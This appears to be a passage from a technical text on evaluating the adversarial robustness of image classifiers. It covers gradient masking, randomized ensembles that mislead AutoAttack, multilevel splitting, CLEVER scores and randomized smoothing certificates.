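Evaluators often suspect gradient masking when a defence contains randomness or a step that has no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024, later published in 2025) produced severe masking without either in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, kept the classifier's weights fixed, and gave the front end at most one pass of adversarial training with a learning rate of around one millionth. Every part of the combined network is differentiable, and the front end has a skip connection, a shortcut that usually helps gradients to flow.

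The table shows the effect on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 500 test images. Zero-order PGD estimates the gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the loss changes, so it doesn't need access to the network's gradients.

| Attack | Classifier alone | With the front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 0% | 88% |
| SQUARE | 1% | 1% |
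| Zero-order PGD | 3% | 5% |
| PGD that bypasses the front end | Not needed | 0% |

Someone who ran only PGD would conclude that a few minutes of extra training had solved the problem of adversarial examples. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack lowered accuracy further, but only to 75%. Because the front end barely changes the image, the bypass attack computes the gradient of the original classifier without the front end, then tests the resulting perturbation on the complete network.

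A front end that barely changes the image can still have a misleading gradient, like the earlier ripple with a height of 0.01 and a slope of 100. The gradients Boytsov and colleagues recorded are consistent with this. None was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% were smaller than 0.01 in size, so the gradients hadn't vanished. But the most extreme values tended to be ten to a hundred times larger with the front end than without it. Zero-order PGD is less affected because it compares the loss at points a short distance apart, which smooths out ripples narrower than that distance.

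Boytsov and colleagues did not measure variance under noise, but if the front end hardly alters the classifier's outputs, it should hardly alter their variance either. The variance would then correctly show no improvement, even though the PGD result rose from 0% to 88%. Measuring variance under noise can therefore provide a useful warning when a defence seems to gain a lot of robust accuracy but its variance does not fall.

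Enlarging the perturbation also showed that the attack was failing against the networks with front ends. Their accuracy was still above zero at a limit of 1, where an attacker can replace the input with any image, whereas the accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell quickly as the limit grew. For comparison, Boytsov and colleagues ran standard and zero-order PGD on three adversarially trained ResNets without front ends. Standard PGD was stronger on all three, leaving accuracy 9 to 13 points lower than zero-order PGD did.

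SQUARE is not always a reliable safeguard. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, standard PGD reduced an undefended vision transformer's accuracy to 0%, but the same network kept 18% accuracy under SQUARE and 60% under zero-order PGD. High accuracy under black-box attacks alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even for a classifier with no defence.

### Randomized ensembles that defeat AutoAttack

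Boytsov and colleagues next combined three networks and chose one at random to answer each query. This largely defeats SQUARE, which keeps a coloured patch if the margin falls, because the margin can now fall due to a change of network rather than the patch. With three ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under SQUARE was 76%, compared with 1% for a single network. Standard PGD still reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 2%, because the networks were so alike that a perturbation made for one usually worked on the others.

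The randomness and the front ends together protect against both kinds of attack. The next table gives results for networks that had adversarial training with a limit of 2/255 before Boytsov and colleagues added the front ends. The attack limit was 8/255. Each row except the last includes the attacks in the rows above it, and the last row is a separate attack.

| Attack | One network | Randomized ensemble of three |
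|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| SQUARE added | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Perturbations made without the front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

AutoAttack overestimated the single network's robust accuracy by at least 26 points and the ensemble's by at least 73. The gradient attacks on the ensemble averaged over the random choice of network, but the averaged gradient was still misleading because the front end had spoiled every member's gradient.

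Averaging does matter when the ensemble members differ more. Boytsov and colleagues also built randomized ensembles from a ResNet-152, a WideResNet and a vision transformer, all adversarially trained and without a front end. PGD without averaging left 64% to 67% accuracy, whereas AutoAttack with averaging left 29% to 47%, slightly below the members' average accuracy when attacked individually. So if AutoAttack succeeds on one randomized ensemble, an evaluator can't assume that it will work on another.

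AutoAttack's settings also need checking, because the standard version doesn't average gradients. The version for randomized classifiers averages them over 20 draws but leaves out SQUARE, which Boytsov and colleagues added themselves. AutoAttack prints an easily missed warning when it detects randomness. A classifier can also be random by accident, because a network left in training mode keeps using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Classifying the same image twice and comparing the scores is a quick way to detect this.

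### The re-evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The randomized defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, combines its predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop one fooled layer from deciding the result. The rule is modelled on a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

A classifier can be vulnerable even when attacks on it produce perturbations that look meaningful to people, so checking its robustness still requires a strong attack. Perturbations against the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence looked like the attacker's target class, which can suggest that the network relies on the same features as people do. The adaptive attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* still reduced its accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

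Before they built the stronger attack, the evaluators had seen not only the spiky loss surface but also that the earlier attack passed a unit test only 60% of the time. Such tests, including one that Zimmermann and colleagues proposed in 2022, alter the classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the limit. A sound attack should find it almost every time. Because the right answer is known, unlike in a comparison between attacks, a failure can't be mistaken for robustness.

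The first version of the re-evaluation also had a bug, which allowed perturbations far larger than the stated limit and made the defence look weaker than it was. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected evaluation. Fort published a note in 2025 on implementation errors in attacks on this type of defence. Evaluators can catch such bugs by saving the final attacked images, measuring their distance from the originals with separate code, and running the unmodified classifier on them. They should do this after any resizing or conversion of pixel values, since a limit of 8/255 allows a different amount of change if the code stores pixels on another scale.

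## Estimating the tail or certifying a radius instead

Variance reduces the distribution of losses to one number, which doesn't show how bad the worst losses are. An evaluator can estimate the upper end of the distribution directly from the same noisy copies of an input. A developer can also have the classifier return its most common answer across noisy copies, and can then prove that small attacks won't change that answer.

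### The worst losses under noise

Two classifiers can have the same mean and variance of the loss under noise but very different extremes. For example, one might have a loss of 0 on half the noisy copies of an image and 1 on the other half, while the other has a loss of 0.45 on 99% of the copies and 5.47 on the remaining 1%.

| Statistic | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
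| Variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% quantile | 1 | 0.45 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 1 | 1.45 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1 | 5.47 |

With cross-entropy and ten classes, a loss of 5.47 is always an error. The 95% quantile makes the second classifier look safer because it doesn't reflect how large the losses beyond it are, and these errors lie beyond it. The mean of the worst losses, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), includes them. To estimate CVaR for the worst 1% of 10,000 copies, an evaluator sorts the losses and averages the 100 largest.

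CVaR also makes the earlier result about reweighting the noise exact. An attacker who may keep only a share q of the noisy copies can raise the average loss as far as the mean loss over the worst share q, which is the CVaR. Variance gives only an upper limit on this average, 5.47 for both classifiers when q is 1%. The second classifier's average loss can reach that limit, while the first's can reach only 1.

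Developers can also train on such measures. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2022 method that minimizes CVaR over random perturbations and a 2024 method that uses entropic value at risk, an upper bound on CVaR. They also describe a hybrid method that uses attacks to look for the largest region where every input is misclassified, then trains on an example from that region.

Estimating the average loss under noise takes much less computation. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2021) found that one noisy copy per image is often enough, because sampling errors cancel across a large data set and a few fragile images contribute most of the loss. The paper presents this average as a complement to the worst case. In its example, a medical classifier might withstand every small perturbation on 80% of scans but often fail under ordinary sensor noise on the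 rest. A hospital might prefer a classifier that is right on 95% of noisy scans overall, even if an attacker could fool it more often.

Estimating the tail for one image takes many noisy copies of it, and 10,000 copies give almost no information about losses that occur once in a million draws.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate very small noise error rates with multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. For a correctly classified image, the method works as follows:

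1. Draw N noisy copies and compute the margin of each.
2. Set a level so that 10% of the copies have margins below it, and discard the rest.
3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are N copies again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin above the level. The acceptance rule also keeps the copies distributed like the original noise, restricted to margins below the level.
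5. Repeat with a new, lower level until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

Suppose a linear margin is 1 without noise and has a standard deviation of 0.2 with it. The levels fall to about 0.74, 0.53, 0.38, 0.26, 0.15 and 0.05, and 29% of the last set of copies are misclassified. The estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or 2.9 in ten million. With 10,000 copies and 250 steps per round, this takes about 15 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 350 million for a relative error of 10%.

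The level would never reach zero if the true error rate were zero, so Webb and colleagues stop and report an estimate of zero once the running product falls below a chosen threshold. An estimate above zero proves that errors exist, because the method has found at least one, but an estimate of zero does not prove that there are none.

They tested splitting on a small network that predicts vehicle collisions, for which exact verification had already determined whether each of 500 properties could fail. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling missed 8 of the 172 that could fail, even with ten billion samples and about 60 times the running time. On a CIFAR-100 network with two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough to compare them. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while plain sampling took about an hour.

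Splitting also makes the half-space formula useful at lower noise levels. Plain sampling with 10,000 copies needs a σ of at least r/3.4 to test for attacks of length r. If an evaluator can measure error rates down to 10⁻¹², σ can be as small as r/7. For the usual L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.4, this lowers the minimum σ from 0.4 to 0.2.

As the noise shrinks, the formula approaches the true adversarial distance for error regions of almost any shape, because the nearest errors become by far the most likely. But in high dimensions the necessary σ can be impractically small. Suppose errors begin at distance d in one direction, but only where 333 other pixel values have also risen. An attacker can raise those values by tiny amounts, adding almost nothing to the distance. Random noise raises all of them only once in about 10¹⁰⁰ draws, so at σ = d/7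 the error rate is about 10⁻¹¹² and the formula overestimates the distance by a factor of three. Even the lowest threshold that Webb and colleagues used, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, would set the estimated error rate to zero. They acknowledge that the distance to the closest error may matter more than the error rate against a real adversary, and that their method can miss errors this rare.

The method also depends on margins falling gradually towards the errors. If an isolated pocket of errors lies among copies with high margins, the early rounds may discard every copy near it.

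*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) replaces the margin with a learned score of how close a noisy copy is to known errors. On MNIST, this made the average estimation error 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a tuned conventional version. The paper also proves that, if the estimate at each level is not too high on average, then with 95% probability the running estimate never exceeds 20 times the true value, whichever level the evaluator stops at. This bound limits overestimation of the risk but not underestimation, which is the more dangerous mistake when deciding whether a classifier is safe.

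### The CLEVER score

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, which estimates the distance to the nearest error rather than how often errors occur, as splitting does. If the margin against a rival class is m, and its gradient is never longer than G within some distance of the image, the margin can't reach zero at a distance less than m/G. The smallest such ratio over all rival classes is a lower bound on the adversarial distance, up to the edge of the region searched. For L-infinity attacks, G is the largest sum of absolute gradient values, so the score covers a case that Gaussian noise handles badly.

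Finding G exactly is infeasible for large networks, so Weng and colleagues estimate it from random points. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 points within an L2 or L-infinity distance of 5 of the input, and record the length of the longest gradient in each batch. Extreme value theory shows that the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distribution. Weng and colleagues fit one of these, the reverse Weibull family, to the 500 maxima. This family has a finite upper end, which they use as their estimate of G.

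The next table compares the L2 scores of three ImageNet networks with the perturbations that the Carlini–Wagner attack found. The attack looks for the shortest perturbation, and here it targeted the class with the second-highest score.

| Network | Average attack length | Average CLEVER score | Images with a score above the attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.134 | 1% |
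| MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0% |

A score above the attack length cannot be a valid lower bound, because the attack found an error closer to the image than the score. For Inception-v3, the share of images with such scores rose to 25% when the attack targeted the least likely class.

The reverse Weibull family fitted the sampled maxima well on nearly all images, but the fit covers only gradients at randomly sampled points. On ImageNet, a random point at an L2 distance of 5 has typically moved only 0.013 in the direction an attacker would choose, while the average attack has a length of about 0.2. If the margin becomes steeper along the attacker's path, the samples will probably miss it.

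Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to an ordinary network. The rounding hardly changes the image, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER rates a vulnerable network as perfectly robust. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp, narrow enough that random points almost never land on it. The function then satisfies the theory's conditions, but CLEVER still fails, without any warning to the user.

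In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that the score is for designers who know how their network works. A designer can keep the rounding when running the network but ignore it when computing gradients, a technique Athalye and colleagues had introduced for attacks. On a DenseNet for ImageNet, the average score against the runner-up class fell from 0.142 without a defence to 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither defence inflated it.

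The reply answers the objection when the designer knows which component masks the gradient, but not when training has produced the masking throughout a network or when nobody suspects it. Masking can also lower the score. The earlier ripple, with a height of 0.01 and a slope of 100, would make the CLEVER score much smaller than the true distance.

Weng and colleagues also developed a version that uses the gradient g at the image and the largest curvature h nearby. The lower bound is the distance r that solves |g|r + ½hr² = m. With a margin of 1, a gradient of zero and a curvature of 10, r is 0.45, which matches the adversarial distance in the earlier curved example. In practice, they still have to estimate the largest curvature from samples.

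Extreme value theory also appears in newer verification work. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples to estimate the range of values inside a network and bounds the worst-case error of those estimates. The bound can become too loose to be useful when the input has many dimensions or the network changes steeply.

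### Learning the worst noise distribution

All these noise tests require someone to choose a distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, instead search for the distribution that causes the most errors within a limit on perturbation size. Their small network outputs the parameters of a Gaussian mixture. The researchers draw perturbations from this mixture at low resolution, enlarge them to the size of the image and squash them to fit the limit. They train the network to lower the classifier's margins on the perturbed images, then count the classifier's errors on test images under fresh draws.

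The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that each network had originally classified correctly. The L-infinity limit was 16/255, and the mixtures had seven components.

| Network | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.4% | 86.8% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-50 | 94.2% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 89.1% | 74.5% | 0.0% |

ResNet-18 was the most accurate of the four networks under Gaussian noise but third under learned noise. None of them withstood AutoAttack at this limit, so good results under either kind of noise did not mean that a network could withstand a real attack.

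Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that accuracy under the worst allowed distribution lies between robust accuracy and accuracy under any one distribution in the set. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation for a given image, the worst distribution is the strongest attack. The method therefore covers the range from random noise to attacks, as Rossolini's directional risk does.

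The measured figures are more conservative than those from a test with Gaussian noise, but they aren't true minimums and can still overestimate robustness. A distribution that may depend on both the image and its label can lower accuracy at least as much as one that depends only on the label. Yet ResNet-18 kept 76.3% accuracy under the more flexible distribution and 64.9% under the label-only one, so the search for the more flexible distribution must have missed the worst case by at least 11 percentage points.

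### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier so that its behaviour under noise does imply a guarantee against attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier as the one that returns whichever class the original, or base, classifier predicts most often under Gaussian noise. Suppose that the base classifier gives class A with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB. If pA is larger than pB, the smoothed classifier returns A for every perturbation with an L2 length below

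R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

To see why, consider an attack δ of length r. It shifts the centre of the noise, which multiplies the probability density at a point x + z by

exp(δ·z/σ² − r²/(2σ²))

This factor grows as z moves along δ. The worst base classifier that pA allows for this attack therefore has all its errors beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In this worst case, the probability of A after the attack is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). By the same reasoning, the probability of any other class can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two expressions are equal when r = R, so no shorter attack can change the most likely class.

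With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, and

R = 0.125 × 4.65 = 0.58

The half-space formula gives the same 0.58 for a noise error rate of 1%. This is a guaranteed minimum for the smoothed classifier, whatever the shape of the error set, but only an estimate for the base classifier, because the formula assumes a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the base classifier than pA and pB.

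**The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier.** In the example, the base classifier could still make errors in a thin region 0.05 from the image, too small to add much to the 1% error rate. An attacker who moves the image there fools the base classifier but barely changes the vote. A developer who measures pA, computes a radius of 0.58 and then deploys the base classifier alone has no guarantee.

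### What a certificate costs

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class and 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence bound on its probability. They set pB to one minus that bound, and abstain if the bound is one half or less. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, certifying an image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

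The number of copies limits the radius that the evaluator can certify, even if every copy receives the same class. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius is about 3.8σ. Certifying 4σ takes about 220,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

Predicting a class takes fewer noisy copies than certifying a radius. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who can't change the winning class may still push the vote close enough to a tie to force an abstention.

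Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy. The base classifier has to recognize very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues train it on images with noise of the same σ. A larger σ allows larger radii but destroys more detail. The table gives their ImageNet results, with the best σ for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label doesn't change within that radius.

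| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Best σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

High-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into a 56 by 56 one and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four, while usually leaving the object recognizable. Developers can therefore use a larger σ at higher resolutions and certify larger radii.

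### Lower variance and larger radii

Smoothing provides the proof that the argument of Bashivan and colleagues lacked. Take two classes, and let the base classifier's margin under noise have a positive mean m and a standard deviation s. Cantelli's inequality shows that noise leaves the margin positive with probability at least m²/(m² + s²). If m is larger than s, the smoothed classifier therefore has a guaranteed radius of at least

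σΦ⁻¹(m²/(m² + s²))

With σ = 0.25 and m/s = 2, this radius is 0.21. Halving the variance without changing the mean raises it to 0.31. If the margins are normally distributed, pA is Φ(m/s) and the radius is σm/s, which gives 0.50 at the original variance and 0.71 at half that variance. This is also the adversarial distance of a linear classifier with an original margin of m, but here the boundary can have any shape.

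Horváth and colleagues use this connection to argue for ensembles as base classifiers. They average the scores of k networks that differ only in their random seeds. Averaging multiplies both the margin's variance from training and its variance from input noise by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k. This is the earlier formula for correlated averages, where ζ is the correlation and can differ between the two variances.

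For several classes, they use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the correct class wins with probability at least

1 − Σ Var(z_i)/(E z_i)²

where z_i is the margin over rival class i, the sum covers all the rivals, and every mean margin is positive. Their variance includes the randomness of training, so the bound describes a randomly trained ensemble. To certify a particular ensemble, they still count its predictions on noisy copies. The condition on the mean matters as well, because averaging makes a wrong vote more certain if the mean margin is negative.

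For one CIFAR-10 image, their fitted model predicts that replacing a single ResNet-20 with an ensemble of 50 would increase the expected certified radius by 191%. Keeping the single network and using 50 times as many noisy copies of the image would increase it by only 28%. The ensemble helps more because it raises pA itself, while extra copies only make the estimate of pA more precise.

Their measured gains were smaller. The table compares single ResNet-110 networks with ensembles of ten on 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5. The average radius counts wrong answers and abstentions as zero.

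| Training method | Average radius, one network | Average radius, ten networks | Certified accuracy at 1.0, one network | Certified accuracy at 1.0, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.535 | 0.648 | 22.0% | 29.8% |
| Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 | 37.2% | 38.8% |

Consistency training penalizes predictions that change under noise, and SmoothAdv trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier. Ensembling helps less when the networks are trained with these methods, which makes sense if the methods already remove some of the variance that averaging reduces. On ImageNet, ensembles of three networks increased the average certified radius by 5% to 11%.

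An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation per noisy copy, but three to five provide most of the benefit. Horváth and colleagues also save computation by testing a fixed radius in stages, starting with 100 copies and continuing only if the result is unclear. This reduced the number of copies by a factor of up to 55 at a radius of 0.25 and about 6 at a radius of 1.5.

Certified accuracy remains well below the accuracy classifiers keep under the best-known attacks. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so a certificate at 1.75 covers it. The SmoothAdv ensemble had a certified accuracy of 25.0% at that radius and an accuracy of 52.4% on clean images. The best ensemble of Li and colleagues kept 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at almost the same L-infinity limit and had 85.7% on clean images, but a stronger attack could lower the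 first figure. The certified figures date from 2019 and 2021, so they illustrate the trade-off rather than the best guarantees available in 2026.
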